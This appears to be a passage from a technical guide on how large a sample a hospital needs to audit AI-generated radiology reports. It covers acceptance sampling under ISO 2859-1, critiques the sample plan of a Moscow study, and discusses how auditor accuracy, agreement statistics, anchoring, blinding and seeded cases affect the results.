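If an audit of 80 reports finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 3.7%. At that true rate, a sample of 80 would contain no errors only 5% of the time. A hospital with this audit result could therefore still have released about 370 faulty reports among 10,000. If the audit finds no errors in 300 reports, the limit falls to 1%. If it finds two errors in 80 reports, the limit rises to 7.7%.

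When the hospital expects to find some errors and wants to estimate the rate within a margin *d*, the usual formula is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

An audit needs about 750 reports to estimate an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point. The hospital has to guess the rate before it starts, but many calculators assume 50% instead, which gives the largest sample for a given margin. With a margin of five points, that sample is 385 reports. *Radiographer Preliminary Image Evaluation Accuracy in Interpreting Paediatric Trauma Radiographs*, an audit of human radiographers, uses this figure to justify its sample. For an error rate near 2%, 385 reports would give a range of about 0.6% to 3.4%. This range is probably too wide to decide whether a product is safe, since the top is more than five times the bottom.

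Estimating what share of a particular abnormality the software misses takes an even larger sample, because most reports don't involve that abnormality. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service for the Simultaneous Assessment*, which tested image-analysis software on CT, calculated that 59 scans with an abnormality were needed to estimate sensitivity to within ten percentage points. A quarter of scans were expected to have one, so the study needed 236 scans. If a hospital wanted 59 cases of pneumothorax and only 2% of its X-rays showed one, it would need 2,950 X-rays.

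A hospital may also have to show that its error rate is below a limit, for example under a contract. Suppose the limit is 2% and the true rate is 1%. A sample of 149 reports with no errors would be enough, but 78% of samples that size would contain at least one error. To have an 80% chance of showing that it meets the limit, the hospital needs to audit about 970 reports, and it passes if they contain no more than 12 errors.

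*Performance of an AI-powered visualization software platform for precision surgery* describes a study planned this way, though its radiologists approved or rejected outlines that software had drawn on breast images, not reports. The study aimed to show that the approval rate was above 65%, assuming that the true rate was at least 75%. This required 88 cases, and the target was raised to 100 in case some reviews went missing. The sample could be small because the gap between the limit and the expected rate was ten points. A hospital trying to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% rate would need a larger sample because the gap is only one point.

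### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

The precision of an estimated error rate depends on how many reports the auditors read and hardly at all on the share of all reports they sample. Many audits still set the sample as a share, as Telemedicine Clinic does when it sends at least 5% of elective reports for a second read. A fixed share is easy to budget for and gives busy radiologists regular feedback.

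| Reports released a month | 5% sample | Chance of seeing no case of a 1-in-1,000 error | Upper limit on the error rate if the sample is clean |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | under 1% | 0.06% |

The same rule leaves the smallest hospital knowing very little, while the largest may be reading more reports than it needs.

The percentage of examinations an audit needs to cover depends on how many the department performs and what error rate the audit assumes. *Reducing risk in the emergency department* describes an audit of human radiographers' comments that covered about 14.7% of the department's 42,765 examinations a year. The recommended sample was 13.7%, for a margin of error of one percentage point at 90% confidence. That figure matches a calculation that assumes an error rate of 50%, which gives about 5,840 examinations.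 For the same precision, a department with 4,000 examinations a year would have to audit 63% of them, and a network with a million would have to audit 0.7%. If the audit had assumed an error rate of 5%, about 1,250 examinations would have been enough.

### Passing or failing a batch

Sometimes the hospital doesn't need to know the exact rate, only whether last month's reports were good enough. Factories answer this question with acceptance sampling. The hospital draws *n* reports and passes the whole batch if it finds no more than *c* errors, where *c* is the acceptance number. The chance that a batch with a true error rate *p* passes is:

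P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to *c*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* reports out of *n*. A graph of this chance against the true error rate, called an operating characteristic curve, is the best single description of what an audit can detect.

The plan can mistakenly fail a good batch (the supplier's risk) or pass a bad one (the consumer's risk). The hospital therefore has to choose one error rate it considers good and one it considers bad, and decide how often it can tolerate each mistake. It then looks for the smallest sample that meets these conditions.

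Suppose an audit should pass batches with a 1% error rate at least 95% of the time, and batches with a 5% error rate no more than 10% of the time. It needs to sample 132 reports and pass a batch if no more than 3 have errors. If the 10% limit applies to batches with a 3% error rate instead, it needs to sample 390 reports and allow up to 7 with errors. The sample nearly triples because a 3% error rate is harder to distinguish from 1% than a 5% rate is.

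### Where Moscow's sample of 80 came from

Moscow's experts reviewed 80 random mammograms a month to score the Celsus software. The number comes from *Approaches to Sampling for Quality Control of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research* (2023), by Chetverikov, Arzamasov and colleagues, most of whom worked at the city's telemedicine centre. They were planning checks of image-analysis software in batches of 1,000 to 100,000 studies and had too few experts to review more than a small sample.

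They treated a defect rate of 1% as good and 10% as bad, and wanted a supplier's risk of no more than 5% and a consumer's risk of no more than 10%. They fixed the acceptance number at 2 and compared four sample sizes:

| Sample size | Risk of passing a batch with 10% defects | Risk of failing a batch with 1% defects |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 41% | 0% |
| 50 | 11% | 1% |
| 80 | 1% | 5% |
| 138 | 0% | 16% |

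These figures are correct, and of the four sizes only 80 meets both conditions. With the same acceptance number, any sample from 52 to 82 would also meet them, but choosing a number near the top of that range was sensible because it gives patients more protection. The last row shows why a larger sample isn't automatically better. If the acceptance number stays at 2, the plan fails more good batches as the sample grows.

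The plan is weak at detecting defect rates between 1% and 10%. It passes a batch with a 3% defect rate about 57% of the time and one with a 5% rate about 23% of the time, even though a 5% rate means 500 faulty reports a month at a hospital that produces 10,000. Auditing 52 more reports a month, for a total of 132, and using an acceptance number of 3 would lower the pass rate at 5% to one in ten.

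The 10% limit is also hard to justify for clinical errors. Chetverikov and colleagues took it from an earlier finding that no more than 10% of the studies in a batch had "technological defects". It describes how often the software had technical problems and was not chosen as the maximum acceptable rate of wrong diagnoses. Moscow nevertheless used the same sample size to judge Celsus's clinical accuracy. A hospital auditing AI-generated reports can use the method, but it should choose its own limit.

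A second table in the paper is easy to misread. It lists a supplier's risk of 32.3% for the plan with 80 studies and an acceptance number of 2, compared with 5% in the first table. The higher figure matches a true defect rate of 2.5% (two in 80) instead of 1%. The second table also lists a supplier's risk of zero for every plan that allows no defects, which is true only if the batch contains none. With 1% defects, a sample of 80 and an acceptance number of 0 would fail the batch 55% of the time.

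### What ISO 2859-1 actually recommends

Chetverikov and colleagues also looked for a plan in ISO 2859-1, an international standard for acceptance sampling that covers records as well as factory goods. They used the Russian version, GOST R's *Statistical methods. Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2007), which is identical to ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999).

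The standard is organised around the acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst average defect rate that the buyer still considers satisfactory. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the user first chooses an AQL and how strict the inspection should be. The batch size then determines a code letter, which together with the AQL gives a sample size and an acceptance number.

According to the Moscow paper, an AQL of 10% gives a sample of 125 with an acceptance number of 0 for batches of 501 to 10,000 studies, and a sample of 500 with an acceptance number of 1 for batches of 10,001 to 150,000. This can't be right, because a sample of 125 from a batch with 10% defects will contain 12 or 13 defects on average, so a plan that allows none would almost never pass a batch at the supposedly acceptable rate.

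The full tables in *Guidelines for sampling wines and musts prior to analysis* (2022), published by OIV, an intergovernmental wine organisation, confirm the mistake, because both quoted plans belong to an AQL of 0.10%. For an AQL of 10%, a sample of 125 may contain up to 21 defects and still pass. ASTM, an American standards body, also gives 125 as the minimum sample for an AQL of 0.10%.

The supplier's risks in the paper, 11.8% and 9.02%, also fit a true defect rate of 0.10%, at which the two plans would fail 11.8% and 9.0% of batches. At 10%, they would fail practically all of them. The team may have read "0.10" in the table as a proportion instead of a percentage.

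The slip didn't affect the choice of 80, which came from the team's own calculations, but it could mislead a hospital that copied the quoted plan. With a sample of 125 reports and no errors allowed, the hospital would fail 72% of batches that had a 1% error rate.

Looking up 10% correctly wouldn't have helped either, because the AQL is a defect rate at which a batch should usually pass, and the team wanted batches with 10% defects to fail. The team considered a 1% rate good. For an AQL of 1% and a batch of 501 to 1,200 studies, the standard recommends a sample of 80 and an acceptance number of 2, which is the plan the team had already chosen. For 10,000 reports, it recommends a sample of 200 and an acceptance number of 5. That plan passes a batch with a 5% error rate only 6% of the time, but passes one with a 3% rate 44% of the time.

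The standard allows this weakness because it doesn't rely on a single batch. ISO says the purpose is to put economic and psychological pressure on a supplier to keep its average quality up over a long series of batches. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), an older standard of the same kind, states that the AQL alone doesn't give the chance of accepting an individual batch. It also states that choosing an AQL doesn't entitle the supplier to deliver defective items.

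Much of the protection comes from rules for switching to stricter inspection. Under the American standard, two failures within five consecutive batches trigger tightened inspection. If five batches then fail under tightened inspection, acceptance sampling stops until the supplier has fixed the problem. For a sample of 80 and an AQL of 1%, tightening lowers the acceptance number from 2 to 1, which reduces the chance of passing a batch with a 3% error rate from 57% to 30%.

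A hospital that audits 80 reports a month and has a steady 3% error rate has a 72% chance of triggering tightened inspection within five months. At a 1% error rate, the chance is 2%. Chetverikov and colleagues decided not to use switching, so they had to judge each month's result on its own. ISO (2020) has a separate set of plans for isolated batches, which suit a one-off audit better. These plans are based on the rate the buyer wants to reject and usually have a consumer's risk below 10%.

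The current edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) applies to a series of batches from one producer using one production process. A major software update arguably changes the process, so the hospital should start a new series when it installs one. The edition also lets buyers skip randomly chosen batches from suppliers with consistently good results. This would be risky for AI-generated reports because the vendor could change the model in a skipped month. Earlier editions printed an operating curve for every plan, but this one explains how to calculate the curve, which a hospital can do in a spreadsheet with the formula above.

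Jenkins, Peck and Fernando (2023), in *Development of an approach to monitor the manufacturing consistency*, used the standard well to plan checks on batches of rapid HIV tests. They compared the operating curves of six plans instead of taking the first one the table offered. They rejected one plan because it was too lenient when 2–3% of tests were faulty, and three others because those would fail too many batches at the 0.1–0.2% fault rate seen in practice. The plan they chose uses 80 positive samples and allows one wrong result. It rejects over 90% of batches with a true sensitivity of 95% or lower and accepts more than 80% of those at 99% or higher.

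### Detecting a change

A hospital may want to know whether a software update has made the reports worse. This takes more reports than estimating a single rate, because chance affects the results before and after the update. For two periods with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of reports needed in each is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a change that is real. For a rise from 2% to 4%:

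*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

So the hospital needs about 1,140 reports from before the update and 1,140 from after it. With 500 in each period, it would have only a 46% chance of detecting that the error rate had doubled, and with 80, the chance would be at most about 10%. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small audit is therefore almost no evidence that the error rate stayed the same.

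Auditing quickly becomes impractical as errors get rarer. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the hospital needs to audit about 2,320 reports in each period. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, it needs about 23,500 in each period, more than twice as many as it releases in a month.

A hospital that knows its usual error rate from several thousand earlier audits can reduce the work by treating that rate as fixed and reading only new reports. It then needs about 480 of them to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. Charting the running total of results as they arrive can also help it detect a lasting change sooner than comparing two separate months.

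The other way is to run the old and new versions of the software on the same images. Each pair of reports then describes the same patient, so differences between patients don't affect the comparison. Suppose the update introduces errors into 3% of reports and removes them from 1%, which again raises the error rate from 2% to 4%. The hospital would need about 780 images, compared with 2,280 for two separate samples. The vendor would have to keep the old version available.

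### When a few auditors read all the reports

The formulas so far treat each audited report as a separate piece of evidence, but one auditor's verdicts tend to resemble each other. If a strict auditor reads 100 reports, the results partly reflect the auditor's strictness. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two verdicts from the same auditor are no more alike than two from different auditors, and 1 if each auditor gives every report the same verdict. When each auditor reads *m* reports:

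Effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Suppose five auditors share 500 reports, so each reads 100, and the correlation is 0.02. The effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 99 × 0.02), or about 168, meaning the 500 readings provide as much information as about 168 independent ones. If the error rate is 2%, the margin of error grows from about 1.2 percentage points to 2.1.

At an average error rate of 2%, even a correlation of 0.02 means that the error rates individual auditors record typically differ from the average by about two percentage points. One auditor might record a rate near zero and another a rate of 4%. The 0.02 is an assumption, so a hospital should estimate the correlation from its own results once it has some.

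Giving the same five auditors more reports hardly helps. With 1,000 reports, the effective sample size rises only to about 200, and it can never exceed 250 (five divided by 0.02). Sharing the original 500 among 25 auditors raises it to about 360. This is a practical advantage of a large remote pool, as long as the hospital assigns cases to auditors at random. If one auditor reads all the intensive care X-rays, nobody can tell whether a high error rate comes from a strict auditor or difficult images. Using the same auditors in both periods helps with comparisons over time, because much of the effect of their personal strictness cancels out.

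Reports can also be alike for reasons unrelated to the auditor. The emergency department audit of radiographers reviewed every eligible examination from each Wednesday and Sunday, about 60 a day. Examinations on the same day share staff and equipment. If their correlation were also 0.02, the year's roughly 6,300 examinations would be as informative as about 2,900 independent ones. A hospital that audits software would do better to spread the sample over the whole month and avoid several X-rays of the same patient.

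Jenkins and colleagues faced a similar problem with their HIV tests, because suitable blood samples were scarce. They calculated that if they tested 80 samples once each and got no wrong results, they could be 95% confident that sensitivity was at least 95.4%. If they instead tested 20 samples four times each, again with no wrong results in 80 tests, the lower bound would be 92.2%.

### Sample sizes and reading time

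The table assumes that an auditor takes six minutes to read a case and score the report. That may be reasonable for a chest X-ray, but a CT scan with earlier studies could take several times as long. The hours don't include adjudication, and the sample sizes don't allow for differences between auditors. For example, with 25 auditors and a correlation of 0.02 between scores from the same auditor, a hospital would need about 820 reports to get as much information as 500 independent ones would provide.

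On these assumptions, 50 hours a month is enough to audit 500 reports. A sample of that size can distinguish a 1% error rate from a 3% rate fairly reliably, but it is too small to detect a doubling from 2% to 4% between one month and the next, or for auditors to be confident of seeing a fault that affects one report in 1,000.

| Error rate | Aim | Reports to audit | Reading hours |
|---|---|---:|---:|
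| 0.1% | See at least one error (95% chance) | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1% | See at least one error (95% chance) | 300 | 30 |
| Unknown | Show that the rate is below 3.7%, if no errors turn up | 80 | 8 |
| 2% | Estimate the rate to within one percentage point | 750 | 75 |
| 1% | Show that the rate is below 2% (80% chance of success) | 970 | 97 |
| 1% or 10% | Pass the first and fail the second (acceptance number 2) | 80 | 8 |
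| 1% or 5% | Pass the first and fail the second (acceptance number 3) | 132 | 13 |
| 1% or 3% | Pass the first and fail the second (acceptance number 7) | 390 | 39 |
| 2% rising to 4% | Detect the change (80% power) | 1,140 in each period | 228 in total |
| 1% rising to 2% | Detect the change (80% power) | 2,320 in each period | 464 in total |

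## Measuring how reliable the auditors are

The sample sizes above assume that auditors catch every error and never flag a correct report. Real auditors miss some errors and flag some correct reports. When errors are rare, even good auditors can flag more correct reports than incorrect ones. The hospital therefore needs to measure the auditors' accuracy as well as the software's.

### How auditors' mistakes change the error rate

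Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI-generated reports contain a clinically significant error, a true rate of 2%. Auditors with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity catch 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag 3% of the correct reports.

| | Wrong reports | Correct reports | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Audited | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 16 | 29 | 45 |
| Passed | 4 | 951 | 955 |

The auditors measure an error rate of 4.5%, more than twice the true one, and about 65% of their flags are false. They rarely misjudge a correct report, but false flags still outnumber true ones because the auditors read 49 correct reports for every wrong one.

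For a true error rate *p*, the rate the audit observes is:

Observed = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, *p* = (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154 / 0.77, or 2%.

False flags can also make an acceptable batch fail a pass-or-fail audit. The plan that samples 132 reports and allows three errors should pass a batch with a 1% error rate 95% of the time. If every flag from these auditors counted as an error, the same batch would pass only 26% of the time, and the hospital would repeatedly blame the vendor for its auditors' false alarms.

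Adjudication removes most of the false flags. If a second auditor re-reads every flagged case and a third decides when the first two disagree, the measured error rate in the example falls to about 1.7%, and only one confirmed error in ten is false. This assumes that all three auditors are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. The measured rate is then slightly below the true rate, because nobody re-reads the four wrong reports that the first auditor passed.

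### When the correction becomes unstable

The correction depends heavily on specificity. An observed rate of 4.54% corrects to 3.3% if specificity is 98%, 2.0% if it is 97% and 0.7% if it is 96%. At 95%, the formula gives an impossible −0.6%. Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity at 97%, the corrected rate is 2.3% if sensitivity is 70% and 1.8% if it is 90%.

When the observed rate is close to the false alarm rate (1 − specificity), the formula subtracts two similar numbers, so the hospital can rely on the result only if it knows its auditors' specificity very precisely. To measure a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point, the hospital needs about 1,120 reports that it knows to be correct.

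Even when the hospital knows both figures exactly, the correction increases the random error in the estimate. With perfect auditors, a sample of 500 reports estimates a 2% error rate to within about 1.2 points. With the auditors in the example, the margin is 2.4 points, so the interval runs from zero to 4.4%. Reducing that margin to one point takes about 2,800 reports, compared with 750 for perfect auditors.

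The formula can't give an error rate when sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%. For example, an auditor who flags 3% of reports at random has a sensitivity of 3% and a specificity of 97%, and no calculation can estimate the error rate from random flags.

A steadier method is to adjudicate every flag first. If adjudication removes all the false flags and keeps all the real ones, the hospital only has to divide the confirmed rate by the sensitivity to estimate the true error rate. In the example, that gives 1.6% / 0.80 = 2%. The earlier figures need the same correction. An audit of 300 reports that finds no errors puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%, and finding at least one instance of an error that occurs in one in 1,000 reports, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,750 reports instead of 3,000.

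### How often radiologists agree about the same report

Frequent disagreement between auditors shows that at least some of them are wrong or using different standards, but agreement doesn't prove that they are right. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when two people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

*Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012) found low agreement between radiologists using RADPEER. Twenty-one subspecialist radiologists scored 25 cases from a hospital's quality database in which someone had already recorded a discrepancy with a human reading. They had the images, the reason for the examination and a description of the discrepancy, so they didn't have to find it themselves. Kappa was 0.11 on the four-level scale then in use, and rose only to 0.20 when the researchers combined the scores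 into two groups, 1 or 2 and 3 or 4.

In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy at all, though one dissenter among the 21 would be enough to count as disagreement. Health Imaging quotes the researchers' conclusion that the scoring system "has little worth". That conclusion may be too harsh, because cases that colleagues have already disputed are probably harder to score than most.

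Radiologists can agree more closely on a narrower question. In *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, two radiologists graded discrepancies in 70 human-written reports on patients with multiple myeloma and agreed with a kappa of 0.67.

The choice of images also affects kappa. *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* gives kappas of 0.58, 0.41 and 0.23 for three sets of images that a group of 12 UK radiographers read for themselves. The number of readers differed between sets, which may explain part of the spread. A hospital can't assume that a kappa from another study applies to its own auditors and cases.

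Radiologists' agreement on AI-generated reports was moderate at best in the studies that measured it. For *TransXplainRRG*, two radiologists sorted 100 AI-generated chest X-ray reports by the risk they posed to the patient: immediate, long-term, both or none. They chose the same category for 55% of reports, with a kappa of 0.30. The weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.45. The first radiologist rated 34 reports as no risk, but with agreement this low, another radiologist's count could easily differ.

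Sharma and colleagues had three radiologists review each chest X-ray report and measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). It was 0.44 for the overall scores. Reviewers changed or added 671 sentences in the AI and human reports combined, and in 553 of these cases (82%) only one of the three reviewers made the change.

This still overstates the agreement, because two reviewers counted as agreeing even if they changed the same sentence in different ways. One AI-generated report listed the tip of a catheter as being in a large vein near the heart. One radiologist changed the location to a second vein, another changed it to a third, and the last accepted the sentence as written.

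When only one of the three reviewers flagged an error, that reviewer may have raised a false alarm, or the other two may have missed a real error. The later consensus review rejected some of the errors marked as critical, so some flags were probably false alarms. That review didn't cover the reports that nobody had marked as critical, so the study can't show how many critical errors all three reviewers missed.

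Experts seem to disagree more about how severe errors are than about what counts as an error. In *RadMatch*, experts counted errors in body CT reports, and their agreement was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant ones. These figures are Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two experts rank the reports in the same order by number of errors. The lower figure may also be partly due to significant errors being fewer, since a small difference in the count can then change the ranking more. On a set of chest X-ray reports, agreement was 0.81.

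An audit program can have auditors record what they see and where, and have a small, stable group grade the severity of every confirmed error. The group may still be too strict or too lenient, but its standard will change less from month to month than the average standard of a rotating pool.

### Why kappa misleads when errors are rare

Kappa compares the observed agreement, *A*, with the agreement expected by chance, *E*:

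Kappa = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

When nearly every report is correct, two auditors who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. This chance agreement, *E*, is then close to 1, and a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa considerably.

The radiologists who reviewed reports for *TransXplainRRG* also labeled them safe or unsafe. They agreed 100% of the time, but kappa was undefined. This happens if both radiologists call every report safe, because chance agreement is then also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

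In the table below, two auditors from the earlier example, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, independently read the same reports. The share of reports that are wrong is 2% in the first case and 50% in the second.

| | 2% of reports wrong | 50% of reports wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reports on which they agree | 94% | 81% |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Share of one auditor's flags that the other also raises | 30% | 77% |

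The auditors are equally good in both columns, but their kappa is poor in the first and respectable in the second. A kappa from a study with many errors therefore can't serve as a target for a routine audit. The rarity of errors is a less convincing explanation for the low RADPEER result, because every case in that study came from a database of discrepancies.

Gwet's AC1 avoids this problem by estimating chance agreement differently. But it overstates reliability in an audit, because a score of 0.93 mostly reflects the many correct reports that both auditors passed. *MonteRET* (2026) uses AC1 for four radiologists who scored AI-generated chest CT reports. It compares each radiologist with the majority vote, which includes that radiologist's own vote, so agreement will look higher than it would between individual radiologists.

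The most useful figure for a hospital is in the last row, which shows how likely one auditor is to flag a report that the other has flagged. If that chance is only 30%, the hospital shouldn't count an unconfirmed flag as an error. It should publish this figure with the number of reports flagged by both auditors, by only one and by neither, so that readers can calculate any statistic they prefer.

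High raw agreement can also mean that auditors are not checking carefully. According to *Radiology peer review at the workstation*, reviewers in the Canadian RADPEER scheme agreed with 99.1% of their colleagues' earlier reports. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) estimates that 3–5% of everyday reports contain an error or discrepancy. If 3% of the Canadian reports did, the reviewers caught at most 30% of those reports. The true share may have been lower than 3%, because the scheme covered outpatients and left out CT and MRI.

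### Reading the images or the report first

An auditor who reads the AI-generated report before opening the images may be influenced by its findings, an effect called anchoring. If the report says that the lungs are clear, the auditor may search them less carefully. Reading the images first can also bias the audit, because an auditor who has committed to a different reading may be slow to admit that the software was right.

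The strongest evidence of anchoring is the mammogram experiment described earlier, in which even very experienced radiologists did much worse when shown a wrong AI suggestion. But they were making diagnoses, and auditors may be more sceptical because their job is to find mistakes.

Controlled studies of AI drafts offer limited evidence of how reliable auditors are. In the pilot by Acosta and colleagues, simulated drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. The team found no significant difference in accuracy between reports written from drafts with planted errors and those written from the standard template, but only about 15 reports came from the drafts with errors.

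The template is also a kind of anchor, because it describes a normal chest. The study therefore compared two anchors, and readers who began with a blank page might have done better or worse than either group. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not, which would help readers check invented findings but not notice omitted ones. The effect on speed also varied between readers. One reader's average time fell from 717 seconds to 398, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015.

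This pilot and Sridharan and colleagues' timing study both tested radiologists who were writing reports rather than auditing them, and neither compared reading the images first with reading the draft first. The evidence for either order in an audit is therefore indirect.

*Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) provides some of that evidence. Two chest radiologists independently searched for nine types of finding in 2,407 X-rays that human readers had reported as normal, then resolved their disagreements together. They found something unreported in 342 (14.2%), whereas the Canadian reviewers questioned 0.9% of reports while reading new scans.

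Much of this gap must come from differences in the patients, the definition of a finding and the purpose of the review. For example, Kaviani and colleagues counted small scars and old rib fractures, which another radiologist might reasonably ignore. But deliberately searching the image probably explains some of the gap, and an auditor can't find omissions by checking a report sentence by sentence.

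A hospital can use both orders on each case:

1. The auditor reads the images, earlier scans and clinical history, records the important findings and locks the record.
2. The auditor opens the AI-generated report and checks each statement against the images.
3. The auditor marks the errors and may revise the first reading, but the system keeps both versions.

The first step protects the search for omissions. The second catches invented findings and findings reported on the wrong side, and it lets the auditor see anything the software detected that they had missed. If auditors often withdraw a finding after reading the report, the hospital should adjudicate a sample of those cases to see whether the report corrected an error or led the auditor to abandon a correct reading.

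This takes longer than checking the report alone, so a hospital may want to test whether it is worthwhile by randomly assigning reports with known errors to the two methods. To distinguish a sensitivity of 65% from one of 80% with the usual 80% power, the hospital needs about 135 such reports for each method.

A reference report can also anchor auditors' judgments. Radiologists in *MonteRET* were instructed to compare each AI-generated report with a reference report, one body region at a time. As with automated text scoring, any mistakes in the reference report carry over into the audit.

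### Hiding who wrote the report

Auditors who know that software wrote a report may judge it more harshly than they would a colleague's. They may also trust it more, especially if they have used the product for months and rarely seen it fail. Since the bias could go either way, the hospital can't correct for it without measuring it.

Blinding means hiding from auditors whether AI or a radiologist wrote each report. It only works if the queue contains both kinds, so a hospital that audits only AI-generated reports needs to mix in some written by its radiologists. Auditing these also gives the hospital a human error rate measured by the same auditors.

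Removing the label that identifies a report as AI-generated may not be enough to hide its origin from auditors. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to tell AI-generated ultrasound reports from human-written ones. The radiologists were right 85% of the time when the AI reports were unedited. After a human edited each report for an average of 68 seconds, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give. The abstract describes the model's reports as "indistinguishable" from expert-written ones, but this was true only of the edited versions.

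The hospital can't edit the reports enough to hide which ones the software wrote, because it needs to audit the software's own text. It can put both kinds of report into the same layout and remove standard disclaimers, but it shouldn't have a language model rewrite them in a common style, since that can change how certain a finding sounds. It can also ask auditors to guess the source of each report after they submit their score. If they guess right 85% of the time, the hospital shouldn't describe the audit as blind.

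The hospital can also measure the bias directly by showing the same reports to two randomly chosen groups of auditors and telling only one group which reports are AI-generated. If the informed group flags more of the AI-generated reports, adjudication can show whether it caught more errors or just raised more false alarms.

Auditors also shouldn't know why a case is in their queue. If they know that a second program flagged a report, they may search until they find something, and their results will be a poor measure of how they perform on random cases.

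### Seeded cases

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to count how many seeded errors the auditors catch.

RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024) describes a test in which Roman Gertz and colleagues at University Hospital of Cologne inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 human-written reports and had human readers look for them. The errors included omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusion between left and right. Two senior radiologists found an average of 134 errors (89.3%), and the better of the two found 94.7%. Four less senior readers, two of them residents, found an average of 120 (80.0%).

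The study tested text proofreading, so its figures don't measure how well radiologists detect a report that disagrees with the image. Also, half of the reports contained errors, far more than in a typical audit. People who find errors regularly may stay more alert than people who see one in every 50 reports. The sensitivity of an image audit could therefore be well below 80%.

The best seeded cases are real mistakes by the same software that adjudication or later tests have already confirmed. Artificial errors are easier to make but may also be easier to spot. For example, if someone deletes "small left pneumothorax" from the findings but leaves in the recommendation for a follow-up X-ray, the auditor can catch the omission without looking at the image. The set should include both faint and obvious abnormalities, in roughly the proportions the hospital expects among real errors. Otherwise,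 the measured sensitivity will apply only to errors that are easy to spot.

Suppose a hospital adds 25 seeded cases a month, each containing one known error, to a random sample of 500. At six minutes each, the seeded cases add two and a half hours of work a month. If the auditors have caught 40 of the 50 errors after two months, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%.

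This estimate of sensitivity is precise enough for most purposes. If adjudication confirms errors in eight of 500 random reports (1.6%), dividing by the 80% sensitivity gives an estimated error rate of 2.0%. Uncertainty about sensitivity alone would give a range of 1.8% to 2.4%, whereas chance in the random sample gives a range of about 0.9% to 3.9%. The hospital would therefore improve the estimate more by auditing extra random reports than by adding seeded ones.

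Judging an individual auditor takes much longer. Someone who catches eight of ten seeded errors could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 49% to 94%, so the hospital should pool several months of results before it retrains or removes anyone. It still needs some individual results, because a change of auditor can look like a change in the software. This may have happened when Moscow's mammography score dipped after a new expert took over.

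Seeding correct reports to measure specificity is less practical because the hospital would need so many. Adjudicating the auditors' flags already provides an estimate of specificity. If auditors read 500 random reports and adjudicators reject 15 of their flags, the false alarm rate is about 3%. The estimate depends on the adjudicators' accuracy, and they may reject a real error because it is hard to see.

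The hospital should tell auditors that the queue contains seeded cases, but not which cases they are. It also has to keep the altered reports out of patients' records and exclude them from the software's error rate. If an auditor phones about an urgent finding in a seeded case, someone has to stop the call from reaching a ward.

### Duplicate reads

A hospital can also estimate how many errors its auditors miss by having two of them read the same reports independently. Suppose that, after adjudication, the first auditor has found 20 real errors and the second 18, with 12 in common, so that together they have found 26 different errors.

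The second auditor's 18 errors serve as a test of the first, who caught 12 of them, or two-thirds. If the first auditor also caught two-thirds of all the errors, the 20 found imply a total of 30:

Estimated total = 20 × 18 / 12 = 30

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and the same method can estimate how many errors two auditors missed. Here, there were probably about four errors that neither auditor found. The second auditor found 12 of the 20 errors that the first auditor found, which gives the second auditor an estimated sensitivity of 60%.

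The estimate assumes that the two auditors miss errors independently of each other. In radiology this is rarely true, because some abnormalities are hard for everyone to see. Suppose the reports had also missed 15 nodules too faint for either auditor to see. The auditors' lists would not change, so the formula would still give 30 errors, but the true total would be 45. The first auditor's sensitivity would be 44% instead of 67%.

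Kaviani and colleagues offer some evidence that the findings radiologists miss are also hard for software to detect. They ran an AI program from Qure.ai on the X-rays with findings that the original readers had missed, and it detected 69 of 131 (53%). Its score for distinguishing X-rays with clinically important lung nodules from those without was 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They suggest this is because missed findings are often subtle. A second radiologist would presumably find them hard to detect too.

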